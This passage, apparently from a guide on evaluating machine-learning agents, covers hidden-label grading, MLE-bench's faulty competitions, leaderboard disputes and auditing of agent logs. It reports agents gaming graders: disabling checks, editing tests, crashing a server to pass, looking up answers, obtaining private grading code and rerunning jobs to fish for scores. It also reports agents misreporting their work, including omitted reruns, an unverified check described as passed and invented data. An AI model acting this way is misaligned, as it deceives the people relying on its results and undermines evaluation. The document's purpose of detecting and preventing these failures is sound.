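For most tables, the user only has to remove the label column from the hidden rows. The agent then can't copy those labels, train on them or use them to choose a threshold. It also can't look at its mistakes on those rows, which is often how a data scientist finds the next improvement, so it has to set aside some of its training data to find mistakes it can study.

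In some tasks the inputs contain the answers. A language model predicts each piece of a text from the pieces before it, so anyone who has the text has the labels. *MELD* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating research agents, measures such models on a fixed set of about 10.5 million tokens of web text. The file that holds this text is blank inside the sandbox where the agents' code runs, and a private scorer outside the sandbox reads the real file.

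Hiding the inputs also stops an agent from labelling the hidden rows by hand or finding them in a public copy of the dataset. But the agent then has to deliver code that works on rows it has never seen, and the code may crash during grading if one of those rows contains an unexpected category.

The user also has to decide how much internet access to give the agent. *MELD* disables it for candidates in its image and language tasks, while Toledo and colleagues allowed it only for downloading software packages and pretrained models. Blocking all access stops the agent from looking up answers, but the user then has to supply any pretrained model the agent might reasonably need.

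### Running the candidate away from the scorer

Labels in a separate folder are not safe if the agent's code can reach the folder or alter the scoring program. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* lists scorers that an agent can modify, bypass or shadow. An agent can shadow a scorer, for example, by leaving a file with the same name as the scoring module in the working folder, so that Python loads the agent's file instead.

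The safest arrangement uses two separate environments. A clean container (an isolated environment with its own files) receives the candidate's script, the training data and the unlabelled hidden rows. The script trains its model, writes a table of predictions and stops. A different program, which holds the labels and never runs the agent's code, then reads the table:

```python
def grade(path, y, stage):        # y: hidden labels, indexed by row id
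    p = pd.read_csv(path).set_index("id")["prediction"]
    if (not p.index.is_unique or set(p.index) != set(y.index)
            or p.isna().any()):
        return "invalid file"
    score = roc_auc_score(y, p.loc[y.index])   # matched by id
    save_privately(path, stage, score)
    return score if stage == "search" else "received"
```

Grading with hidden labels prevents most errors in A − B, the difference between the printed score and the required metric, because the grader applies the same correct formula to all the rows for every candidate. The agent can still submit predictions matched to the wrong identifiers, but that candidate will score low and the search will drop it.

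The container has to be clean each time, or one candidate could leave behind an altered file that helps the next. *MELD* restores its protected scoring files before every validation. For its game-playing tasks, it rebuilds the whole evaluation folder each time it scores a candidate. It also isolates the opponent's randomness so that the candidate can't use it to predict the opponent's moves.

The computing time depends on who trains the model. If the agent trains a candidate in its own workspace and the grader trains it again, every candidate takes twice as long. A grader that accepts the saved model avoids this but cannot verify which rows the agent trained it on. In a system like AIDE, the language model only writes the script, and a surrounding program runs it. That program can run the script in the clean container, so each candidate needs training only once.

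### What the agent learns from the grader

MLE-bench lets the agent check only whether its submission file is valid. This protects the test set, but the agent must guide its search with a score it computes itself, so a bug or leak in its validation can lead it to choose worse solutions. A grader that scores submissions on a separate hidden set during the search removes this problem without exposing the test set.

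Each score also reveals a little about the search labels. One-bit (yes-or-no) feedback reveals much less, and it didn't hurt the agents' results in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues. But it doesn't show the agent how close a failed attempt came, which could matter more on tasks where progress comes in small steps. The Ladder is a compromise that releases a rounded score only after a clear improvement.

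The grader shouldn't return any score from the selection set or the test set during the run. Its error messages shouldn't reveal labels either. "Row 417 has no prediction" is harmless, but a message that prints the lines of data around the failure may include labels.

### Using different rows for the final choice

A selection set with fresh labels removes the advantage of candidates that merely happened to suit the search rows.

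The organisers of a contest on the platform AIcrowd describe a thorough version of this in a forum thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. The contest's test cases are small neural networks with random starting values, so the organisers can generate as many as they like. They will rerun each participant's selected entries on new networks, made from private seeds that neither phase of the contest used, and only these results will decide the prizes. They plan to use statistical analysis to choose how many networks they need to separate close competitors. A hospital can't generate new patients, so it has to reserve some of its existing records for grading.

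The winner's score on the selection set is still slightly too high, so the figure to report comes from the test set.

### Hidden Consistent Evaluation in AIRA2

AIRA2, the Meta agent with the scoring bug and record results discussed earlier, uses a grader of this kind, which Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. They split each task's data into a training set (80 percent), a search set (10 percent) and a selection set (10 percent). The benchmark's own test set is separate from all three.

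The search set stays the same throughout the run, and the agents can't see it. AIRA2 uses scores on this set to choose which candidates to develop further, and scores on the selection set to choose the final one. It then submits that candidate without retraining it on the remaining 20 percent of the data. This sacrifices some accuracy, but AIRA2 delivers the same model that the grader scored. Someone has to prepare the splits for each task, although the team expects agents could do this too.

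To measure the effect, the team ran AIRA2 with and without hidden grading on 30 MLE-bench tasks, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Without hidden grading, the agents chose their own validation procedure, such as five-fold cross-validation, and reported their own scores. The table shows the average percentile rank against human teams.

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
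| Hidden grading, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Self-reported scores, 8 GPUs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden grading, 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The version that used self-reported scores on eight GPUs did no better after 72 hours of searching than after 24. At 24 hours it was level with a single-GPU version that had hidden grading, but at 72 hours it was seven points behind. For long searches, hidden grading therefore improved results more than seven extra GPUs did.

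Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that performance under self-reporting peaks early and then degrades. The averages at 24 and 72 hours show only that it stopped improving, because the 0.5-point drop is far smaller than the standard errors of about 4. The share of runs that earned a medal rose slightly, from 46.5 to 47.5 percent.

The gap was already 16.5 points after three hours, so most of it can't come from a slow decline over a long search. Hidden grading seems to have helped bad runs more than it improved the best ones. After 24 hours, 57.8 percent of runs with hidden grading had a medal, compared with 46.5 percent without it, but the gold medal rates were close, at 32.2 and 30.7 percent. Faulty scores that ruin whole runs would produce this pattern. If they sent one run in five from the 75th percentile to the bottom, the average would fall by 15 points.

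### Why the paper gives two sizes for the gain

The table implies a gain of 15.0 points from hidden grading after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 hours, but the paper's text reports gains of 13.0 and 18.4.

One possible reason is that the two versions had different numbers of runs. The full system's medal rates are all consistent with 90 runs, the expected three on each of 30 tasks. The self-reporting version's rates are consistent with 101 runs. For example, 46.5 percent is 47 out of 101, and no whole number out of 90 rounds to it. Some tasks therefore had extra runs, which gives those tasks more weight in an average over runs than in an average over tasks. The result could differ by a percentage point or two depending on which average the team used for the text.

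The smaller figures may also measure something narrower. The text links them to a shaded region in a graph that also shows how AIRA2 would have done if it had picked the winner on the search set. If the region ends at that curve, the missing 2.0 and 1.3 points are the extra benefit of picking the winner on the selection set, which would fit the team's description of this benefit as marginal.

Both explanations are guesses. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to use a hidden grader, because the standard errors in the table imply an uncertainty of about 5.5 points for each gain.

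### Overfitting or noise?

Toledo and colleagues describe the loss from choosing by validation score as "systematic overfitting". In longer runs of up to 90 hours, their agents' validation results kept climbing while the test results eventually fell. The tree-search agent began to decline after about 50 hours. One of the greedy agents kept improving until its medal rate peaked at about 53 percent, then declined too. The paper also attributes the gap to finite samples and recommends submitting several candidates as a hedge against validation noise.

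Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, now blame the evaluation. They say that agents that keep changing their validation split sometimes get an easy one, that bugs sometimes produce a perfect score, and that the search then builds on these false successes.

The paper's main evidence against overfitting comes from the runs with hidden grading. Candidates chosen for their search-set scores and those chosen on the unseen selection set did almost equally well on the test set, and test performance kept rising for 72 hours under both methods. If the agents had overfitted to the search set, the candidates chosen on it should have done clearly worse, and the gap should have grown with time.

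This is good evidence that AIRA2 didn't seriously overfit to a hidden search set. It is much weaker evidence about agents that report their own scores, because those agents could read their validation labels and adapt to them in ways AIRA2 couldn't. Hidden grading may have stopped overfitting that occurred before it was introduced.

The ablation can't settle this because it changes several things at once. Hidden grading keeps the split fixed, hides the labels, replaces the agent's scoring code and adds a separate set for the final choice. It also reduces the training data, which should lower performance. It can save time too, because an agent that no longer runs five-fold cross-validation can try more candidates. The total effect is large, but any of these changes could cause most of it.

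To calculate how much lucky splits alone could distort the score, suppose there are 5,000 labelled rows and 100 equally good candidates, each 80 percent accurate, with errors correlated at 0.9.

| How the agent scores each candidate (invented example) | Average excess of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| On the same 1,000 rows | 1.0 points |
| On its own random 1,000 rows | 2.9 points |
| By five-fold cross-validation on all 5,000 rows | 0.4 points |

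Letting each candidate draw its own validation set nearly triples the excess, because some candidates then get easier sets than others. Cross-validation is much less sensitive to the split, since it scores every row however the script divides them. Toledo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation as their agents' measure of success. If the scripts did this, lucky splits can't explain much of the loss in that study, and bugs, leaks and inconsistent metrics become more likely causes. But each script contained its own evaluation code, so some may have used a different method.

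Brilliantov and colleagues provide some independent evidence that consistent validation helps. In their comparison, the agent that reused a single validation pipeline lost less by trusting its own scores than the one that started over each time. Both agents computed their own validation scores, so hiding the labels can't explain the difference.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as overfitting to the validation set. Many statisticians would use the term when a search keeps a candidate because its validation rows were easy. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reserve it for a search that adapts to particular rows. The distinction matters because the remedies for noise are a fixed split, a tested metric and more validation rows, while adaptation requires less feedback or fresh labels.

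A cleaner experiment would test four versions of the same external scoring code, combining fixed or changing splits with visible or hidden labels. Until someone runs it, the most likely explanation is that inconsistent and faulty evaluation caused most of the harm in these agents and overfitting added an unknown amount. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more compute. It could appear sooner on small datasets, where the search set has only a few dozen rows.

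The two ways of choosing nearly tied. This suggests that a user with only enough labels for two hidden sets can also use the search set to pick the winner, and save the other set for one final measurement.

### What hidden labels do not reveal

A hidden set can contain the same leak as the training data. In the bicycle contest, a user could hide the labels perfectly but draw the search and selection sets at random from the labelled hours, and models could still learn from neighbouring hours. All the hidden scores would be too high and would favour models that interpolate well over models that forecast well. A column recorded too late would also inflate the scores if the hidden rows included it.

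The answers may also be available somewhere else. AIRA2, running with the same configuration on AIRS-Bench, found a public copy of the financial questions and looked up the test answers. A language model may also remember a contest from its training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and that a longer search may give the model more chances to recall one. A recalled solution can work well on new data from that contest, but the agent's score would then be a poor guide to how it will do on a company's private problem.

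Hidden rows usually come from the same source as the training rows, and that source may not resemble the cases the model will be used on. Suppose a model is right for 90 percent of city patients and 60 percent of rural ones, and 95 percent of the records come from the city. It will score about 88.5 percent on any hidden set drawn from those records. In a clinic where half the patients are rural, it will be right 75 percent of the time. Scoring each group separately would expose the problem if the hidden set has enough rural patients. If it doesn't, someone has to collect labels where the model will be used.

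Grading with hidden labels also doesn't test whether the task itself makes sense. Suppose a company wants to know which customers would stay if it offered them a discount, but its data only records who left. An agent could build a model that predicts who leaves with an AUROC of 0.95 on the hidden labels. But the customers it ranks as most likely to leave may be moving abroad, and no discount would keep them.

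## Faults in the independent grader and in leaderboards

A separate grader keeps the agent's mistakes out of the graded score, but the people who build graders make mistakes too. They can leave answers in the public files, prepare the test set wrongly or choose a pass mark that is a poor measure of the model. In the breakdown, these faults fall under D − E, the difference between a model's expected score on fresh data and its graded score.

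Some faults in independent graders and leaderboards are large. In a May 2026 update to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right. MLE-bench's faults are easier to study because its maintainers publish a list of known ones and people argue about its leaderboard in public.

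### Eleven faulty competitions

The MLE-bench repository lists problems with 11 of the 75 competitions.

| Type of fault | Competition | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Public data reveal test labels | Gesture recognition | Test files contain the labels |
| | Smartphone location | Log files make a perfect score trivial |
| | Kidney segmentation | Image information files make a near-perfect score trivial |
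| | Random Acts of Pizza | The pizza giver's username reveals the outcome |
| Shared speakers, wrong labels | Speech recognition | The same speakers are in the training and test data, and the test set has far too many kinds of label |
| Wrongly prepared files | Molecular properties | The structure file lacks the test molecules |
| | Catheter X-rays | The sample submission lacks some columns |
| | Neutrino detection | The data fail the check that they match the official copy |
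| Crowded leaderboard | Toxic comments and two Tabular Playground contests | The top score is barely above the median |

The smartphone leak came from the way MLE-bench makes its test sets. EdanToledo, in *[Issue] Google Smartphone Decimeter Challenge 2022*, explains that Kaggle's own test folder has no such log files. MLE-bench took its test set from the labelled training data, which included the logs. The preparation script deleted the files named "ground_truth" but left the logs, which allow a score of 0, far better than any human team's. EdanToledo credits an agent with finding the problem. The gesture leak also surfaced through an agent, when its developers noticed a perfect score in its logs. Each test file still listed the gestures with their start and end times, so sorting them by start time gave the answer.

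Each competition counts for 1.3 percentage points of the headline medal rate, so the four with leaked labels can add at most 5.3 points. Of these four, only the pizza contest is in the 22-task Lite version, where it counts for 4.5 points. A single fault has a larger effect in smaller selections. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) analyses ten MLE-bench competitions, including two on the list of faults, the pizza contest and a Tabular Playground contest.

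Some faults make the test harder. If the structure file lacks the test molecules, the model has to predict their properties without knowing their shape. An agent that copies the sample submission's columns, which is normally the safest choice, would leave some columns out of its X-ray file. In the speech contest, shared speakers probably make the test easier, while the extra labels make it harder because an agent that follows the task description has no reason to predict them.

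When leaderboard scores are close together, a small difference between test sets can decide whether an agent wins a medal. The human scores come from Kaggle's original test set, while the agent's usually comes from a new one. Suppose the median team has an accuracy of 95.5 percent and bronze requires 95.6 percent. If the new test set is easier by 0.1 percentage points, a model only as good as the median team's will win bronze about half the time.

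Medals can also be too easy to win when few teams took part. *MLE-World* cites a contest on detecting insults that had only 50 teams, so a place in the top five earns gold. In that study, 17 of 18 submissions to the contest won gold, accounting for more than half of all the gold medals. Twelve of the study's 17 tasks produced no gold medals.

### The "Known Leakage" column

The MLE-bench leaderboard has a column headed "Known Leakage". For entries submitted after 24 April 2025, the maintainers mark it when an agent's developers note that the agent uses leaked test labels. A dash therefore means only that the developers did not report using leaked labels, not that anyone checked.

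The maintainers postponed repairs because changing the data would invalidate the existing entries. They plan to release all the fixes at once in a second version, with a column that distinguishes old results from new ones. Until then, they want new entries to include the faulty competitions. The second version doesn't seem to have appeared by November 2026. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, from October, describes the leaderboard as having paused new submissions, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, from November, still uses the pizza contest, which the maintainers say should be dropped.

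Leaving the faults in place gives every entry the same data, but scores from older and newer agents still don't measure the same thing. Newer agents inspect files more thoroughly and are more likely to find the leaked labels, so part of a rise in scores over time could come from leaks that earlier agents missed.

### Agents that receive the hidden test score

MLE-bench's grader is separate from the agent, but the agent's developers download it and run it on their own computers, using labels that come from public Kaggle data. They can therefore connect the grader to their agent and use the hidden test score during the search.

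That practice led to a public dispute in February 2026, when hundredwz (2026), a LoongFlow developer, submitted three runs of the agent in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. The runs had an average medal rate of 62.7 percent. A commenter, AtrixTang, read the published code and objected that LoongFlow graded every candidate against the test answers and used the results to decide which ones to develop further. AtrixTang called this equivalent to training on the test set, since a longer run extracts more information from the labels. Kaggle contestants have to choose a model without seeing private scores, so AtrixTang wanted a separate leaderboard for such entries.

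Picking the best of a few hundred scores on a large test set typically adds about a point to the winner's score, so "equivalent to training on the test set" is too strong a description. But some of MLE-bench's test sets are tiny. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* reports test sets of 64 recordings for a birdsong contest and 29 images for a contest on cleaning up scanned documents. Picking the best of 100 equally good candidates on 64 rows would overstate the winner's accuracy by about 4 points on average, assuming each candidate is 80 percent accurate and their errors are correlated at 0.9.

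Brilliantov and colleagues measured how many medals an agent gains by using the test score, even if only for its final choice. They compared four versions of their agent on 14 MLE-bench tasks.

| Version | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent that can delegate | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three independent agents | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

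Feedback from the test score raises agents' scores by 1.8 to 19.7 points. Agents that are worse at choosing among their own candidates gain more, so the feedback can also change how agents rank.

Another commenter in the LoongFlow thread, JunnHuo, replied that nobody could tell whether entries without public code did the same, and asked for labels on the leaderboard. The maintainer, joe-needham, answered that source code and full details were not mandatory but that the leaderboard had a column for available code. LoongFlow's entry was accepted on 20 February. The maintainers then added a leakage disclaimer and later moved LoongFlow and Disarray, the entry with 77.8 percent, to a separate table of additional submissions. They published little of their reasoning, but the separation is consistent with AtrixTang's argument that these scores measure something different.

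### The case against a separate table

In March 2026, issue 138 in the MLE-bench repository presented the opposing case. Its writer reviewed the published code and papers for every entry they could find and concluded that at least two other agents on the main leaderboard also used test-set information.

The more serious allegation concerns Famou-Agent, which had three entries, including the top one at 64.4 percent. According to the critic, the evaluation code in its public repository ran the MLE-bench grader on each candidate and gave it a fitness of

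f = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) + b,

where s is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower is better, and b is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a candidate with a medal always ranks above one without. Among candidates with the same medal, the better test score wins. A search guided by this formula would be optimising the leaderboard's own measure.

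The Famou-Agent team said its agent used feedback "solely from an independently partitioned validation set". The critic replies that the repository's history contains no code for scoring on a validation set, and that the team emptied the repository on 15 March, after people raised concerns. The code the critic quotes is an example for a single competition, on insults. A developer of a rival agent noted that the link for the newest Famou-Agent entry leads to an earlier version. The published code is therefore a good reason to ask the team for its run logs, but it doesn't prove how the submitted runs were made.

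The critic's other example is KAPSO, listed as Leeroo with 50.7 percent, which grades every valid submission and stops once one wins a medal. The critic notes that KAPSO's paper discloses this and considers a yes-or-no signal much milder than a search guided by the score, but it isn't much milder on a leaderboard that counts medals. Suppose each of 20 candidates independently has a 5 percent chance of a medal. An agent that picks one at random wins a medal in 5 percent of runs, while one that grades them in turn until one wins a medal succeeds in 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent. Real candidates resemble one another, so the difference would be smaller, but the agent would still get another chance after each submission that misses a medal.

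The critic also argues that the main leaderboard was never a fair comparison. Its entries used anything from one older V100 GPU to two H100s, and ran for 12 to 36 hours. Some agents searched the web or came with a store of expert advice. The critic writes that without experiments, nobody can say that test-set feedback matters more than hardware. Existing experiments show that both matter. Choosing by test score added 9 to 13 points to the medal rate in the study by Toledo and colleagues, while AIRA2 ranked 15 percentile points higher with eight GPUs than with one after 24 hours. Users can rent more hardware, but they can't choose by test score in practice because they don't have the labels of future cases.

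The strongest part of the critic's case concerns verification. Of 28 entries on the main leaderboard, only 15 came with a complete implementation. Another eight had partial material and five had no code or technical report at all. The critic's table sorts the same 28 entries by whether they used test-set feedback:

| Critic's finding on test-set feedback | Entries |
|---|---|
| None, judging at least partly by the code | 15 |
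| None, judging only by the team's paper or report | 6 |
| Used, judging by the code | 4 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |

Under the maintainers' policy, entries that nobody could check stayed on the main leaderboard. Disarray lost its place there after its developers reported that it used test-set feedback, and LoongFlow lost its place after its developers published code that showed the same. A team can therefore best avoid a penalty by publishing nothing. To fix this, the critic proposes a single leaderboard with extra columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback.

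The columns would be an improvement, but the leaderboard could add them without keeping a single ranking. Most readers look at the top of a list, and an agent that used the test score for selection would still be there. The leaderboard could rank the entries whose code or logs show no feedback from the test score and list the others below, with a separate category for "unknown". Disclosure would then help an entry, because entries that disclosed nothing would no longer be treated as compliant.

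### A declaration and its gaps

The maintainers paused new submissions on 24 April 2026. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* cites fairness concerns, including concerns about outside knowledge, as one reason. A May submission, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), opens with a new disclosure statement that the software around the agent does not expose any signal derived from the test set to it during a run.

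The declaration covers LoongFlow's method but not feedback that passes through people. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) describes a project in which developers could see the test grades between development iterations, and those grades influenced later engineering. Its main figure is the share of the 22 Lite tasks on which the best result ever recorded won a medal, and the paper warns that this does not estimate how a finished agent would do in one attempt. Another team could work the same way, hide the grades from the agent during each run, and still sign the declaration truthfully.

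It is hard for outsiders to check a claim that an agent chose its submissions by cross-validation alone. BenMyoung made this claim about Cobra Agent in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*. A commenter later found that the agent's tool for checking files ran the full grading command, which outputs the score and medal, instead of the official validity check. BenMyoung replied that the tool discarded this output and returned only whether the file was valid. The published wrapper code is consistent with that reply, but the commenter pointed out that the function that ran the command was not public, so outsiders couldn't see whether the output reached the agent some other way. Run logs could have settled the question, but the team had said it had no plans to share them.

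### Winning solutions from the web and from memory

In the same thread, the commenter raised a different question about AI4Code, a contest to put the parts of a programming notebook back in order. Cobra Agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861, just above the bronze threshold of 0.853. The best of the 190 other results the commenter examined was 0.836. The commenter counted six design choices in the published code that also appear in the winning Kaggle solution from 2022, such as encoding the whole notebook as one sequence. The commenter didn't allege anything improper, since a language model could have learned the approach from public Kaggle material. BenMyoung had already said that the agent did not use web search.

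MLE-bench's rules forbid agents from viewing solutions online, but this is hard to enforce once an agent has web access. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* points out that MLE-STAR and MARS search the web while they work, with no reported restriction to material about other contests. Other agents, such as MLEvolve, use a knowledge base built in advance, and their builders typically do not say whether they left out the contests used for testing.

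Excluding a contest by name may not be enough to keep its solutions out of an agent's knowledge base. The paper gives the example of the first two prize rounds of the AI Mathematical Olympiad on Kaggle. A gold-medal notebook from the second round reuses code from the winner of the first, so a knowledge base that excludes only the first round would still contain part of its winning solution. For their own benchmark, the researchers made sure that no test contest could have influenced a source contest, blocked 1,985 web address patterns while collecting advice, and gave the tested agent no web search.

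Even with these controls, advice from related contests raised the average score on 12 tasks from 0.30 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is the worst result among each task's main runs and 1 is the best. A knowledge base can therefore be a legitimate and very effective part of an agent, as long as the benchmark's designers make sure it doesn't contain the answers.

Web search causes the same problem outside machine-learning contests. Scale Labs found that search agents located datasets containing the correct answers for about 3 percent of the questions on three common benchmarks. The share is small, but on a difficult benchmark a single percentage point can change the ranking.

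Cutting off web access doesn't stop a model from using what it has memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which, in 23 percent of its attempts, an agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it. Its predecessor never did. The agent kept following those requirements after the auditors changed the task to contradict them, which is hard to explain as good guessing. The paper also tested four public base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). When given a few benchmark questions, some of them wrote out other test questions with their answers. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI says it abandoned that well-known programming benchmark because models had been exposed to it during training.

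*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes a corrected score that counts every leaked example as wrong. Suppose 60 of 1,000 questions leaked, and a model answers 800 correctly, including 57 of the leaked ones. The corrected score is (800 − 57) / 1,000 = 74.3 percent. This is pessimistic, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without seeing them first. Leaving them out gives 743 / 940 = 79.0 percent, which is fairer if the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest. Both corrections require knowing which examples leaked.

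In a Kaggle contest, an agent may have memorised a method rather than the test labels. Its graded score can then be accurate for that contest, but it does not show that the agent would rank as high on a new problem with no published winning solution.

### Cheating cases in NIST's run logs

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, looked for such problems in the logs of its own past evaluations, which tested models from 2025 or earlier on hacking and programming. A language model searched the logs, people confirmed each successful case, and CAISI published the results in late 2025. It distinguishes solution contamination, where an agent gets information it shouldn't have, from grader gaming, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

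On 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used an answer or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3 did. On 498 programming tasks, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software in which someone had already fixed the bug. In five other cases, o4-mini passed the tests with code that clearly would not work as a real fix. In one of them, the bug made an internal check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check.

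Agents gained more by exploiting loopholes in the grader. Fifteen tasks required agents to attack a server through a specific known vulnerability, but the grader checked only the effect on the server. GPT-4o kept sending random data to one server until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. CAISI found such bypasses by five models, and several models discovered the same loopholes.

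Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models tested on the hacking challenges tried to guess the secret answer at least once, and none succeeded. Several models edited the test files on programming tasks, o4-mini most often, with eight cases. These edits had no effect because the grader restores the original files before it runs them. The low number of successes is therefore partly due to the grader, and the same agents could have succeeded more often against a weaker one. CAISI also mistakenly left the answer to one hacking challenge in a configuration file, where agents found it.

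According to OpenAI, some of its agents changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code in July 2026. Evaluators should therefore also test whether an agent can access or change the grader.

### What to publish for each entry

A leaderboard entry should come with enough information for a reader to judge what the score means.

| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Data | Benchmark version, and any competition left out, replaced or repaired |
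| Results | The score on every competition in every run, including failed runs |
| Resources | Language models, hardware and hours per run |
| Outside information | Web access, sources of any knowledge base, pretrained models |
| Test-set feedback | Which test results reached the agent, the software around it or its developers, and when |
| Evidence | Code and run logs, and whether anyone outside the team has checked them |

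Publishing results for each competition takes little effort and can reveal errors that an average hides. The Orze submission reports medals in 20 of the 22 Lite competitions, or 90.9 percent. But its list includes Spaceship Titanic, which isn't one of the 22, and omits the official competition on New York taxi fares, where warlockee attributes the missing medal to a fault in the grader. If the taxi competition is counted as a failure, the result on the official list is 19 of 22, or 86.4 percent.

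An agent's score should be listed with the language model it used, because the model may explain most of the score. Brilliantov and colleagues gave a simple single-session agent the same model, hardware and time as four elaborate systems. The simple agent did at least as well with every leading model they tested. They also note that published results rarely come from more than three runs and that the gaps between top entries can be smaller than the variation between runs. *Praxist* (2026) avoids unequal comparisons by running all its systems on the same pool of hardware and leaving out the public leaderboard's figures.

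Leaderboards should release detailed results only once, after a team has finalized its agent. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulated attacks on leaderboards by repeated submission. A leaderboard that responded to any entry that was best under some weighting of the categories produced false winners in 88 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The range fell to 1 to 76 percent when the leaderboard responded only to a better overall score.

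A benchmark also needs a procedure for entries found to break its rules. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) found that a submission in line for first place had changed the time limits, which its rules don't allow. The organisers said they believed the team had acted in good faith. They replaced the score with a footnote explaining the problem until the team resubmitted, and wrote a checklist for approving later entries.

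The organisers should run the agents behind the top few entries themselves, on a task whose labels the teams have never had. Publishing more details about MLE-bench runs can't replace this test, because every team that downloads the benchmark also has the answers.

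## Auditing the logs, the code and the written report

Most people who receive a score from an agent have no organiser to check it against hidden labels, but they do have the agent's code and usually a run log and a written report. An auditor examines these once mechanical checks have confirmed that the metric is right and the file is valid, and have found no leakage. The auditor reruns the code, traces the reported numbers, counts the runs left out, checks which data the agent used and judges whether the results support the conclusion.

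### Rerunning the code from a clean start

The auditor copies the final code and the original data into an empty environment, installs the recorded package versions and runs the script. The auditor leaves out saved models, cached features and earlier outputs, because a script that loads them can reproduce the old score without redoing the work.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give an example of a problem hidden by old files. They turned five publicly documented problems from automated research into small tasks and ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex twice on each, once with a review system they had built and once without. In one task, Codex had to speed up an experiment pipeline and verify it with a live request to an outside service. All four checks passed, but the program had reused a stored response and sent no live request. Codex reported that the service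 check had passed when it worked without the review system, but with the system it found the stored response and reported that the live connection was still unverified.

A rerun rarely gives the same score, because training usually involves random numbers, so it helps to run the script several times with different seeds (the starting values for those numbers). Suppose three reruns give accuracies of 0.809, 0.812 and 0.815, and the report gives 0.834. The reruns have a standard deviation of only 0.003, so the reported score probably came from a different script, different data or a very lucky run.

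Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same random numbers either. In another of the five tasks, Codex compared an optimisation method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. The parallel version of the program failed, so Codex switched to a serial version, which shared one stream of random numbers among all the problems instead of giving each its own. Without the review system, Codex disclosed the switch but missed its effect on the comparison. With the review system, it restored the separate streams and ran the method again. Only this rerun could show that the mistake was harmless. The method clearly beat the baseline both times, with an average error measure of 30.6 in the flawed run and 28.6 in the corrected one, against 42.6 for the baseline.

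### Tracing the numbers and counting the runs

An auditor should be able to trace every number in the report to a line of logged output, and from there to the version of the script and the data that produced it. The auditor also has to read the script, because a real run can use fake data. One agent in DeltaML-Bench invented its own molecule data and reported the error from a real run on it.

The next step is to count every run that computed the same metric, including abandoned ones, and compare the total with the report. Epoch AI found the most serious problem in its October test of research agents this way. As Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique for language models. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique invented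 by humans that neither model had seen.

Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain by a generous estimate, and 15 percent after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training and excluded the gains that didn't count. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score more likely to occur by chance. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's report left them out.

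To correct the best result of several identical runs for selection bias, an auditor must know how many runs there were, unless all the results are available to average.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, another term for score exploitation, but leave open whether they were intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The logs also show that both methods drew on existing work that the reports barely acknowledged. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably learned of SDPO from its training data. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial version of SDPO, but didn't mention this in its report.

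According to Owen and Bye, the reports by Sol and Fable 5 weren't directly untrue. They described the methods in detail but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Checking each sentence for accuracy would therefore have missed the problem. The auditor has to start from the log and look for what the report omits.

### Comparing the data described with the data used

The auditor counts the rows the script loads for training and scoring, compares the counts with the report, and finds the source of any data the agent added. The third Codex task shows why the source matters. Codex trained a baseline classifier and three alternatives, then had to choose one to deliver.

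| Version | Right answers on 120 validation rows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86 | 71.67% |
| Candidate 1 | 83 | 69.17% |
| Candidate 2 | 86 | 71.67% |
| Candidate 3, with 80 extra training samples | 90 | 75.00% |

Without the review system, Codex noted that the extra samples increased the training set from 200 to 280. It delivered candidate 3 and reported a gain of 3.33 percentage points. With the review system, Codex traced the extra samples and found that 8 of the 80 were slightly altered copies of validation records. It disclosed the leak and delivered the baseline instead.

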